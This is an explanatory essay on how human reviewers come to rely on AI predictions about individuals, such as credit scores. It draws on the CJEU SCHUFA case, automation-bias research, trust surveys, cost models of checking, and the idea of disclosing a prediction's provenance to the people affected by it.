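# Reliance on AI decisions and telling affected people where a prediction came from

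## Predictions about people, the humans who check them, and what provenance means

Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and public agencies use computer systems to make predictions about individual people, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a defendant will offend again. The system takes in data about a person and returns a score, a category or a recommendation. Some systems apply a fixed statistical formula, while others use machine learning, in which software derives rules from records of past cases. The organisation usually assigns a human to check the output before or after it takes effect, on the assumption that a person will catch the system's errors.

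A decision based on an AI prediction involves up to four parties. The developer builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. The reviewer is the human who checks, approves or overrides its outputs. The affected person is the one the prediction is about, who bears its consequences. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a bank builds its own scoring model, and some systems have no reviewer. How well the checking works depends a good deal on what each party knows.

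### One refused loan

A German woman, whom the courts call OQ, applied for a loan and the lender refused her. It had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies lenders with assessments of consumers' creditworthiness. Her dispute with SCHUFA went as far as the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the judgment of the CJEU (2023) sets out who held which information. (SCHUFA's scores rest on "mathematical and statistical procedures", and the judgment does not turn on whether these amount to machine learning.)

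SCHUFA developed the score and knew the most about it, including which characteristics it used and how much weight each carried. SCHUFA places a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. It did not know whether everything in its file on OQ was true, and she said that some of it was not. It did not accept responsibility for the refusal, since its contractual partners made the lending decisions.

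The lender, as deployer, had the score and formally made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases, and a lender in this position could not have told OQ how the score came about because it did not have that information. The lender was therefore passing on a judgment it could not explain.

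This also happens outside Germany and beyond credit bureaus. In a 2026 survey of 196 financial firms by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems reported and 53% of those with high materiality, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These figures cover every use of AI, including internal IT, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that most of the detailed findings come from 105 fuller responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. A firm that buys a system tends to know less about it than the seller. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members of this forum of regulators and industry discussed firms' limited visibility of model design,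 performance changes and update schedules, and the changes that suppliers make, often at short notice. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June add that one product may combine several models, each of which a supplier can update independently. A deployer may therefore be unable to say which versions of the models produced a person's score.

The CJEU judgment does not describe any individual loan officer, so an invented case has to illustrate the reviewer's position. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) imagine one in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, where an officer assesses a small-business applicant with irregular but legitimate income. He thinks she is probably creditworthy, but without much confidence. The scoring system labels her high-risk. He knows that its training data include too few people with gig-economy incomes, but he follows it because it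 has generally served him well. Many real officers would be less informed than he is. A reviewer typically sees the file and the score and may have heard something about the system's weak points, but does not know what the applicant could have told him.

OQ was the only one in the chain who knew her own finances. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96, Verfassungsblog (2023) reports, and outlined its methods in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which elements it had used and how it had weighted them. She believed that some of the data were wrong but could not find out whether they had affected her score. She complained to the regional data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a score on which a lender draws heavily is itself an automated decision under EU law.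 SCHUFA maintained that it had already erased the disputed score by then.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system is competent or reliable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments in which people make decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on the distinction because a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending particularly reliable but still preferred to use them, because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk attached to the decision. So a poll showing that people distrust AI is poor evidence that they check it.

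Overreliance is following a wrong output when one could have known better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat wider definition that includes giving a task to a system that should not have it, but it also treats overreliance as something people do rather than feel. The opposite, underreliance, is rejecting a correct output.

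Counting how often people agree with a system reveals neither. Suppose a score is right for 95 applicants in 100 and a loan officer follows it every time. His decisions will also be right 95 times in 100, quite possibly more often than if he decided alone, but he will have caught none of the five errors. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis object to measures that record only accuracy or agreement with the AI. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

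Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The idea came out of aviation research in the 1990s. In a 1992 simulator study, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, Kathleen Mosier and her co-workers had pilots respond to an engine fire using either a traditional checklist or an automated one that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those with the traditional one.

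Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output. A loan officer makes the same kind of error by refusing a sound applicant because of a mistaken score. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA. She gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flight task with 100 events, and some of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Participants with the aid also followed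 an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although their gauges contradicted each one.

The students with the aid still did better over the whole task, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so the aid was worth having despite these errors. They also underrated it, guessing that it gave correct directives about 82% of the time when it actually did so 94% of the time. Excessive trust in the aid can therefore hardly be the whole explanation for the errors. However, students in a laboratory had little to lose, and a professional might check more carefully.

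Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens in such cases. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a "strong" form, where the person has seen it and still defers to the system, as their loan officer does. Alberdi et al. (2009) had earlier complained that the word "over-reliance" suggests a misunderstanding of these errors and so encourages the wrong remedies, including training. A reviewer who never looks at the contrary evidence may need more time or a different screen, but more time may not help one who looks and then defers.

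On either version, Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was within the person's practical reach. This condition matters more for loans than for cockpits. The pilots had instruments that contradicted the checklist, but a loan officer may have no such evidence, because the applicant is the one who knows the fact that would expose the mistake, such as that a recorded debt belongs to someone else with the same name. If he confirms the refusal, he has not over-relied on the score in the strict sense, and greater vigilance would not have prevented the mistake. Only the applicant could have supplied the missing fact, and she would have needed to know that the debt was in the file.

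### What provenance covers

In data management, provenance is a record of where data came from, where it went and what happened to it on the way. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes extending such records to automated decisions, so that an investigator could trace the chain of inputs behind a decision and its later effects across several organisations. The paper compares this to tracking goods through a supply chain. For a prediction about one person, provenance has four parts.

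| Part | What it records | What the affected person could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the system, who supplied it and who used it | Know whom to question |
| Training | The past cases from which the system learned, and what it learned to predict | Judge whether those cases included people in her situation |
| Version | The exact state that ran: parameters, settings, thresholds and, for a language model, its instructions | Find out whether a known fault applied to her case |
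| Input data | The facts about her that went in, and their sources | Correct what is false |

A model's origin and training are the same for everyone scored by the same version. Only the input data are specific to each person, and they are the part that person is best placed to check. A decision record stores the origin, training, version and input data for one decision about one person.

Projects by IF, a design studio, drew up a label that would show some of this to users of an imaginary council's advice service. It states that the adviser is an AI model and lists who funded it, who trained it and when it was last updated. The label therefore covers origin and roughly indicates the version. It contains nothing about the user's own data, so it would not help someone in OQ's position find a false entry. The designers warn that such information can overwhelm people, and that the fuller disclosure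 they have in mind is very hard to achieve with a single large language model.

Provenance differs from an explanation, which gives the reasons for an output. "Your income varied too much" is an explanation, while "This income figure came from your bank on 3 March, and version 4.2 of the model processed it" is provenance. Either can be sound when the other is missing. An applicant may receive an accurate account of how an unpaid debt lowered her score when the debt is not hers, and she then needs to know the source of the entry. A complete list of sources, however, would not tell her which item had counted against her. SCHUFA's refusal covered both provenance and explanation, since the elements of the calculation are input data and their weighting is part of an explanation.

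The distinction also matters in practice because explanations are becoming harder to produce. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms argued that the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs was not tenable for increasingly complex models. A firm can in principle record which version of a model ran, and on what data, without understanding how the model works. Singh and colleagues draw much the same distinction. They focus on data flows and the organisations involved, and present this as a complement to research on the algorithm itself.

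People also use the word "provenance" for labels that mark media as AI-generated, but those are a separate matter. Such labels show viewers that software made or altered a photograph or video. OQ never doubted that a calculation had produced her score, and a notice confirming this would not have shown her whose calculation it was or whether it started from the right facts.

### The two claims

The first claim is that as reviewers rely more on an AI system, they check it less effectively and catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes. The second is that showing affected people where a prediction came from helps make up for the weaker checking.

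The aviation studies do not establish that checking erodes over time, because they compare people who have an aid with people who do not, rather than following the same people as they grow used to it. Counts of incidents do not establish it either. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures and harms. They found that cases of overreliance increased between 2015 and 2025 while remaining a sustained share of all incidents. Wider use of AI could produce that pattern by itself, even if each user checked as carefully as before.

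Even if checking does erode, disclosing provenance would not necessarily repair it. The affected person has to receive the information in a form she understands, and it has to include something she can compare with what she knows. She also needs the time and confidence to object. For the human review to be meaningful, whoever considers her objection must have the authority, information and training to change the decision, and must not simply default to the system's output. If the objection goes back to an officer who defers to the score, the case only returns to the check that failed.

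Some errors would go unnoticed in any case. A person receives an adverse outcome notice after a decision has gone against her, such as a refusal or a penalty. A patient whose tumour the software missed receives no such notice and has no reason to ask for one. Few borrowers are likely to report a score that is wrong in their favour. Affected people are therefore most likely to catch errors of commission that harm them, and much less likely to catch errors of omission.

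Information about a system may even make people less critical of it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and co-workers in which explaining why an automated aid might err raised participants' trust in it, although the experimenters had told them that the aid made twice as many errors as participants did. Those participants were using the aid and had no refusal to contest, so the result may not apply to someone in OQ's place.

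The claim about repair does not depend on the claim about erosion, either. Provenance could be worth showing even if reviewers are as careful as they ever were. OQ disputed entries in SCHUFA's files, and a loan officer who had only the score could not have found a false entry.

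## What surveys show about trust, use and checking

Many more people use AI than did in 2022, but in most countries where researchers have repeated their survey questions, people have become less willing to say they would rely on it. People sometimes explain the decline in checking by saying that trust in AI has grown, but the surveys do not show that growth.

### Seventeen countries, two years apart

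The broadest evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The team surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It sampled roughly 1,000 people per country and matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region.

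Of the respondents, 66% said they intentionally used AI tools regularly, meaning at least every few months, and 38% used them weekly or daily. The researchers also asked "How willing are you to trust AI?", naming either AI in general or one of three applications, assigned at random. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Willingness was higher for healthcare systems (52%) than for systems that help managers decide whom to hire and promote (42%). It was also higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%).

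An earlier wave of the survey covered seventeen of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers repeated some of its questions word for word.

| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
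| People worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most steeply in Japan, where it dropped from 43% to 21%. Each wave surveyed a new sample, so the figures reflect changes in populations, not in individuals. People who answered before they had heard of ChatGPT may also have understood "AI" differently. Even so, these figures are little evidence of growing trust.

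### American polls

The best evidence for growing trust comes from the United States, where the polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask people every year, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The share who answered "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, when Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,007 adults. It then fell to 27%, still above the 2023 level, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

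This question is about how businesses behave, though, not how well their systems work. Someone could believe that a lender's score is accurate and also that the lender will misuse it.

The Pew Research Center also polls Americans, but asks how they feel about AI. In 2021, 37% of adults felt more concern than excitement about the spread of AI in everyday life. By June 2026, the share had risen to 52% of the 3,488 adults it surveyed (Pew Research Center, 2026). The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 31% to 55%, according to *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern is not quite the same as distrust, since a person may worry about AI because she expects it to work.

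Use has risen over the same period. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The size of the increase is uncertain because Pew changed the question in between, and in 2024 asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. But the research organisation NORC kept its question the same through 2025 and found a similar trend. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November.

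The level of trust found in a poll depends heavily on what the pollster asks. NORC asked its November sample about trust, and the polling company YouGov (2026) asked a differently worded question in February. Quinnipiac University asked people how often they trust what AI tells them (summarised in AI Directory, 2026).

| Poll of US adults | Date | Subject of the question | Answers that express trust |
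|---|---|---|---|
| NORC (1,090 adults) | 7–9 November 2025 | How much they trust the information AI provides | 50% ("a lot" 5%, "some" 45%) |
| YouGov, for *The Economist* | 13–16 February 2026 | How much they trust AI | 35% (at least "a fair amount") |
| Quinnipiac, via AI Directory | Released 30 March 2026 | How often they trust AI-generated information | 21% ("most" or "almost all" of the time) |

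No pollster asked the same question twice in these surveys, so the sharp fall in trust that appears over five months when the results are put in date order is not evidence that trust fell. Only repeated questions can show whether trust is rising or falling. Those mostly show a decline, with Gallup's figures for 2023 to 2025 as the main exception.

The people who use AI most also trust it most, but surveys offer different accounts of how experience affects trust. In NORC's sample, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC concludes that familiarity appears to build confidence. Gillespie and colleagues also find that trust and use go together (a correlation of 0.48), yet they attribute the fall in trust since 2022 to people's growing experience of AI's limits, such as made-up answers.

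These accounts of how experience affects trust are nearly opposite, and neither set of data is enough to show which is right. NORC asked about trust only once, and its daily users may have trusted AI before they started using it. The Melbourne team surveyed different people in each wave. Both patterns could also be true, with more trusting people using AI more while trust gradually falls across the population.

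### What workers say about their own checking

Trust matters here mainly because it might affect whether people check AI output, and some surveys measure checking directly. In the Melbourne study, employees who use AI at work were asked how often they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 34% answered never, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. The headline figure of 66% includes those who answered rarely, so the 42% is a better guide to how common the habit is.

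That number is a share of people, not of outputs, and it does not distinguish a worker who accepts a suggested email greeting from one who accepts a credit assessment. Most of these employees were using general-purpose tools like ChatGPT, often free public versions, and few were probably reviewing predictions about individuals. A single measurement also cannot show whether people used to check more.

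Gillespie and colleagues asked employees about good habits, such as verifying accuracy before using an output or considering a tool's limitations. On average, only about half said they kept these habits most of the time or always. More than half (56%) said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, including those who said it had happened rarely.

The researchers suspect that careless use is more common than people admitted, even in an anonymous survey, because respondents like to present themselves well. Underreporting is also likely because people can report only the lapses they know about, and a loan officer who confirms a mistaken refusal may never learn that it was one. A survey can record whether he thinks he checks, but measuring how many errors he catches requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

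In a smaller survey, published in 2025, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information) to describe occasions on which they had used generative AI, and collected 936 examples. According to Akgun and Toker's summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), workers who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident that they could do it themselves, or could evaluate the AI's output, reported more. General trust in generative AI was not a significant predictor of critical thinking.

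That last result is another reason not to treat opinion polls as evidence about checking. In this survey, confidence in the tool for the task at hand was associated with less critical thinking, but pollsters mostly ask about AI in general. Even if polls had found rising trust, that would not have shown that people were checking less. In experiments, too, participants who say they distrust a system often accept its output anyway.

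Lee and colleagues measured critical thinking by asking people about it, and an association between two answers does not show which caused the other. A worker who sensibly thinks less about a task because the AI handles it well would give the same answers as one who is overconfident and missing errors.

People's confidence in their own judgment may be misplaced too. In the Melbourne study, 55% of people agreed that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, although 61% had no training or education in AI. Lee and colleagues found that this sort of confidence was associated with more critical thinking, but that does not mean the thinking catches more mistakes.

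*Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports that workers in the same survey described their work as shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. On this account, many employees are becoming reviewers of a sort, whether or not their employers have formally given them that role or allowed time for it.

The public seems to count on human reviewers. Four in five people in the Melbourne study said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight, reliability monitoring and independent assurance. The researchers also asked employees how a manager and an AI system should share decisions on matters such as hiring, promotion and pay. The largest group, 45%, chose to give the human three-quarters of the control. Another 14% wanted no AI involvement, and only 12% wanted the AI to have most or all of the control.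 If reviewers in practice default to the system's output, people who accept AI because a human oversees it are relying on a safeguard they do not really have.

### What people want to be told

Large majorities say they want to know when a computer system is involved in decisions about them. The most detailed figures come from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Its *ADM Issues Paper* cites research in which 89% of Australians believed they should have the right to know when automated decision-making (ADM) uses their personal information, if it could affect them.

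That number comes from the regulator's 2023 survey of privacy attitudes, as summarised in Open Legal Blog Archive's *OAIC takeaways from the Commission's latest small-scale privacy attitudes survey* (2023). The regulator has since repeated the survey with 1,504 adults, and the OAIC (2026) reports that 91% support a right to be informed when automated decision-making uses their personal information. The 2023 sample was 1,653, and a two-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance.

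The issues paper also states that 86% of Australians believe government should report publicly on any technology it uses to inform decisions. The figure comes from another study, the 2025 Information Access Study. In a commissioner's foreword, the OAIC (2026) describes the finding more narrowly, as being about technology that informs freedom of information decisions, which determine whether government documents are released to someone who has asked for them. If the narrower description is right, the figure is weak evidence of what people think about technology in welfare or tax decisions, though they might well feel even more strongly about those.

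In the 2026 survey, 95% wanted a right to have businesses delete their data and 88% wanted a right to compensation for a breach of privacy. Respondents could agree to each right without giving up another, so this near-unanimous support does not show which right they would choose if they could have only one, or whether they would read the notice when it came. IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Australian organisations will have to disclose their use of automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

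In the 2026 survey, 96% of Australians wanted some conditions in place before organisations use AI in decisions that may affect them. When asked what organisations should be open about, 79% wanted to be told that AI is being used, 74% wanted to know if their information would go to an outside AI provider, and 63% wanted clear explanations of how the AI reaches its decisions, according to techpartner.news' *Australians more concerned about privacy as trust in AI languishes*.

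More people asked for a fact about who handles their data, which is part of provenance, than for an explanation. The gap may only mean that "clear explanations" sounds like more to read. None of these survey items covers the input data, the training or the version.

People cannot ask about an AI system if they do not know it is being used. In the Melbourne study, 90% of respondents used social media platforms, but 47% did not know that these platforms use AI. The researchers also asked employees of organisations that use AI whether people are told when it makes or informs decisions about them. In advanced economies 50% agreed that they are, compared with 67% in emerging economies. These figures reflect employees' impressions of their own employers, and someone who has never received a notice may not know whether there was a decision to be told about.

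## Why checking can fall off as systems improve

A reviewer can start checking less even if their trust in the system hasn't grown. Once errors become rare, looking for them may no longer be worth the effort, and the reviewer's attention and skill may also decline. Much of this reasoning comes from psychologists who studied factories and cockpits.

### Rare errors, divided attention and lost practice

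Engineers automate an industrial process because a computer controls it better than a person can, and then keep a person to watch the computer and step in when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are badly suited to this job. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers can make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

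Experienced operators may also lose their skill over years of monitoring, yet they have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Loan officers who learned to judge applications before scores were introduced may likewise have skills that their successors lack, and researchers have since looked for a similar loss of skill in clinics.

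The person monitoring the computer also has no good standard for judging its decisions. If a firm uses a computer because human judgment is not adequate for the decision, a human can hardly tell which of the computer's decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A loan officer faces a similar problem when the score draws on far more past cases than he will ever see.

Her argument does not fully apply to loan officers. A control-room operator may watch a display for hours while nothing happens, but a loan officer has to act on every file, so his attention is more likely to go to other work than to lapse from boredom. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, the poorer monitoring that often accompanies automation, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. They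 found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. So a reviewer with a long queue may pass a score unexamined because he has more pressing work, whether or not he believes the score is right.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model shows how these pressures can combine. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the chance that a check finds an error, *L* the loss that a correction averts, and *c* the cost of a check, including the other work that the reviewer puts off. A reviewer who weighs costs against benefits will check a case when

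d × e × L > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has 1,000 cases. Checking a case costs 10 and has a 70% chance of catching an error if there is one, and each correction averts a loss of 400. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a check is worth 28 on average, so the reviewer checks every case and catches 70 of the 100 errors, leaving 30. The developer then supplies a better system, which is wrong in only 3.5% of cases. A check is now worth 9.8 on average, slightly less than it costs, so he stops checking. All 35 errors go uncorrected, five more than with the worse system.

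This reversal depends on fairly specific numbers. If the new system's error rate were below 3%, fewer than 30 errors would remain even with no checking. The jump in remaining errors at the threshold occurs across a wider range of numbers. Checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 3.57%. At 3.6%, about 11 errors remain, compared with 35 at 3.5%. The error rate would have to fall to about 1.1% before the number of remaining errors returned to 11.

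The reviewer may be right to stop checking, because the total cost falls from 22,000 to 14,000. With the old system, checking cost 10,000 and the errors that remained cost 12,000. With the new one, nobody checks and the errors cost 14,000. The deployer therefore saves 10,000, but affected people lose another 2,000.

All this assumes the reviewer cares about the loss as much as the person who suffers it. If he feels only a quarter of it, each error he catches is worth 100 to him, and checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 14.3%. He would not have checked even the old system, because each check would have cost 10 and been worth only 7 to him.

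| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors left if the reviewer feels the whole loss | Errors left if he feels a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 45 (checks) | 45 (checks) |
| 10% | 100 | 30 (checks) | 100 (does not check) |
| 3.6% | 36 | about 11 (checks) | 36 (does not check) |
| 3.5% | 35 | 35 (does not check) | 35 (does not check) |
| 1% | 10 | 10 (does not check) | 10 (does not check) |

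With the reviewer who feels a quarter of the loss, moving from the 10% system to the 3.5% system is an improvement, because he checks neither. But at a 10% error rate, his decision not to check is already wasteful: it leaves losses of 40,000, when checking would have brought the total cost down to 22,000. A more accurate system reduces the deployer's incentive problem with such reviewers but does not remove it.

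In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a more detailed version of this choice. A worker decides whether to do a task himself or delegate it to an AI system, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If he finds an error, he has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail, so finding the error is worth less to him than avoiding the full loss it would cause. His stakes also differ from his employer's. In their example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer.

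Huang and colleagues find that a tiny difference in workers' ability to verify can determine whether they check at all, an abrupt change like the one in the table. AI makes workers who verify well more valuable to the institution and some who verify poorly less valuable, even though each chooses rationally. A more capable AI system can also reduce what the institution gets from some workers, because they delegate too much to it. However, their model covers a single task with a fixed AI system, so it does not describe how a habit of not checking forms over time.

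Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for someone who can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out alone. It is rational for him to accept when

AI's chance of being right ≥ his own chance − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 1 and the stakes are 10, he does better to accept advice from a system that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than he is. He would do so even if he knew both accuracies exactly, so telling him more about the system would not change his mind. Experiments have since measured whether people do reduce their effort when they have AI advice.

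Real reviewers do not know the error rate and have to estimate it from the errors they find. A reviewer who checks every case and catches 70% of errors will find one in about 40 cases at an error rate of 3.6%, and one in about 143 at 1%. Once he stops checking, he finds none, so he cannot tell from his own work if a supplier's update pushes the rate back up to 10%. Lost practice makes this worse. If his chance of finding an error halves to 35%, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 7.1%.

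### The affected person's reasons to check

An applicant bears the whole loss from a wrongful refusal, so she has no reason to discount it as an employee might. She also has only one case to check, and if she was refused, the chance of an error may be well above the system's average. Suppose the system with the 3.5% error rate refuses 200 of the 1,000 applicants, and 20 of its 35 errors are wrongful refusals. Then 10% of refusals are wrong. A check with a 70% chance of exposing an error is worth 28 to her but only 7 to a reviewer who feels a quarter of the loss.

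The effort required may stop her from checking. Without provenance, she may have to ask the lender where the score came from, ask the credit bureau for her file and then complain to a regulator, as OQ did for 20 months without success. If that effort is equivalent to losing 50, it is not worth making for an expected gain of 28. If the refusal letter names the bureau and lists the entries it used, the effort might be equivalent to losing only 5. Provenance can therefore make checking worthwhile even when the error rate and her stake are unchanged. It also improves her chance of finding an error.

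This argument for informing affected people depends on whether their objections lead to corrections. Her 70% chance of exposing an error has to be multiplied by the chance that someone then corrects it. If the lender upholds half of its wrong decisions, the value of her check falls from 28 to 14, and if it upholds all of them, her effort is wasted. The calculation also values everyone's time equally, but a person with little money may have the most to lose from a refusal and the least time to contest it.

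Informing applicants could weaken the reviewer's checking. Suppose the error rate is 5%, and the reviewer, who feels the whole loss, checks every case and misses 15 of the 50 errors. If informed applicants would catch half of the errors themselves, the value of each check to him falls from 14 to 7, and he stops checking. Applicants then catch 25 errors and the other 25 go uncaught, 10 more than before. A deployer could prevent this by requiring him to keep checking. Where reviewers have already stopped, every error that applicants catch is a gain.

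### When colleagues stop checking

The reviewers discussed so far each decided alone, but people also notice how their colleagues work. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who each faced a series of 100 tasks. On each task, they could work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and they tended to choose whichever option looked best given their ability, the costs and their beliefs about the AI. Verifying showed them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gave them a weaker and over-optimistic impression.

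Biswas then connected these people in a network and added "social proof", which made accepting an unchecked answer more attractive when more of a person's neighbours had just done so. In a setting with poor AI and hard tasks, people verified 29% of the time without social proof and 0.2% of the time when it was strongest. Overreliance, measured by weighting unchecked answers by how wrong they are, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. When people learned only from their neighbours' experiences of the AI, without social proof, overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 in both types of network Biswas tried.

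Checking declined gradually in the simulation, although Huang and colleagues predict abrupt changes. Both could be right, because reviewers who differ in skill and workload would stop checking at different points. An office's overall rate of checking could then fall gradually even if each person stopped suddenly. Biswas points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice.

The simulation only partly supports the idea that better systems make matters worse. For people working without a network on hard tasks, better AI reduced overreliance from 0.28 to 0.12. But their average shortfall from the best choices open to them rose from 0.17 to 0.44, because they rarely relied on their own judgment when it was better than the AI's.

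Biswas also tried three remedies at a moderate level of social proof, where people verified only 4% of the time. Making their neighbours' verification visible raised the figure to 100%, weakening the social proof raised it to 17%, and reducing the effort of verification to a quarter raised it to only 12%. The last result suggests that making checks easier does little once skipping them has become normal. However, Biswas made the pull of visible verification more than three times as strong as the pull of unchecked use, which favoured that remedy in the comparison. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the effort of verification was also the strongest influence on overreliance in the same difficult setting.

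Biswas did not calibrate the model to data, so these numbers are not forecasts for a real office. The model reproduces the direction of some known patterns, such as people losing trust in an algorithm after seeing it err, but not their size. It also keeps the AI's quality constant throughout each run, so it does not simulate what happens as a system improves. Biswas suggests testing the predictions with records of how often people check AI output and whether they check less after seeing colleagues skip the check.

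### Audits, liability, planted errors and selective review

The simple model leaves out everyone who might check the reviewer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight in layers. A radiologist may correct one AI-generated report, while a system designer watches for declining performance across many reports and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. People who look at many results together can notice a rising error rate even when the reviewer has stopped checking.

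Audits can also give the reviewer a reason to check, but the penalty may have to be large. Suppose auditors re-examine one case in 20 and find every error in those cases. The reviewer who feels a quarter of the loss and uses the system with the 3.5% error rate will then check only if the penalty for each missed error they find is more than about 6,200, which is over 15 times the loss to the affected person. Auditing more cases or giving him more time for each file would reduce the penalty needed.

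Liability makes the deployer bear more of the loss, but it changes the reviewer's behaviour only if the deployer passes some of that pressure on to the reviewer. It can also backfire, because a reviewer who fears blame may follow the score more often if that is the easiest decision to defend. The Canadian judges and lawyers similarly used tools they doubted in order to reduce their own risk.

A deployer can also plant cases with wrong outputs and record whether reviewers catch them. In the example, one planted error for every 100 real cases raises the error rate the reviewer faces from 3.5% to about 4.5%. If missing a planted error is as bad for him as missing a real one, a check is now worth about 12.5 and he resumes checking. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to artificially increase a computer's failures, because the operator would stop trusting it. Her objection is weaker if reviewers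 learn afterwards which errors were planted, though they might still reject more correct outputs.

She preferred to keep operators in practice, either by training them on a simulator or by giving them hands-on control for a short period in each shift. The computer model in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the finding that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. A lender could do something similar by hiding the score on some files until the officer has made his own assessment.

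Selective review changes the model more fundamentally, because errors are not spread evenly. Suppose the system with the 3.5% error rate can flag 200 doubtful cases that contain 25 of its 35 errors. Checking a flagged case is worth 35 to a reviewer who bears the whole loss from an error, so he checks those 200 cases and leaves the other 800. About 18 errors remain instead of 35, and he does a fifth of the checks that reviewing every case would require.

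Holstein and colleagues paid 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The other two earned 3 pence plus a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. When the bonus was available only on images where the AI's confidence was low, people over-relied on the AI less and made better decisions. When it was available on every image, some people pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. The task was far simpler than assessing a borrower, but the result suggests that rewarding effort only on doubtful cases can work better than rewarding it on every case.

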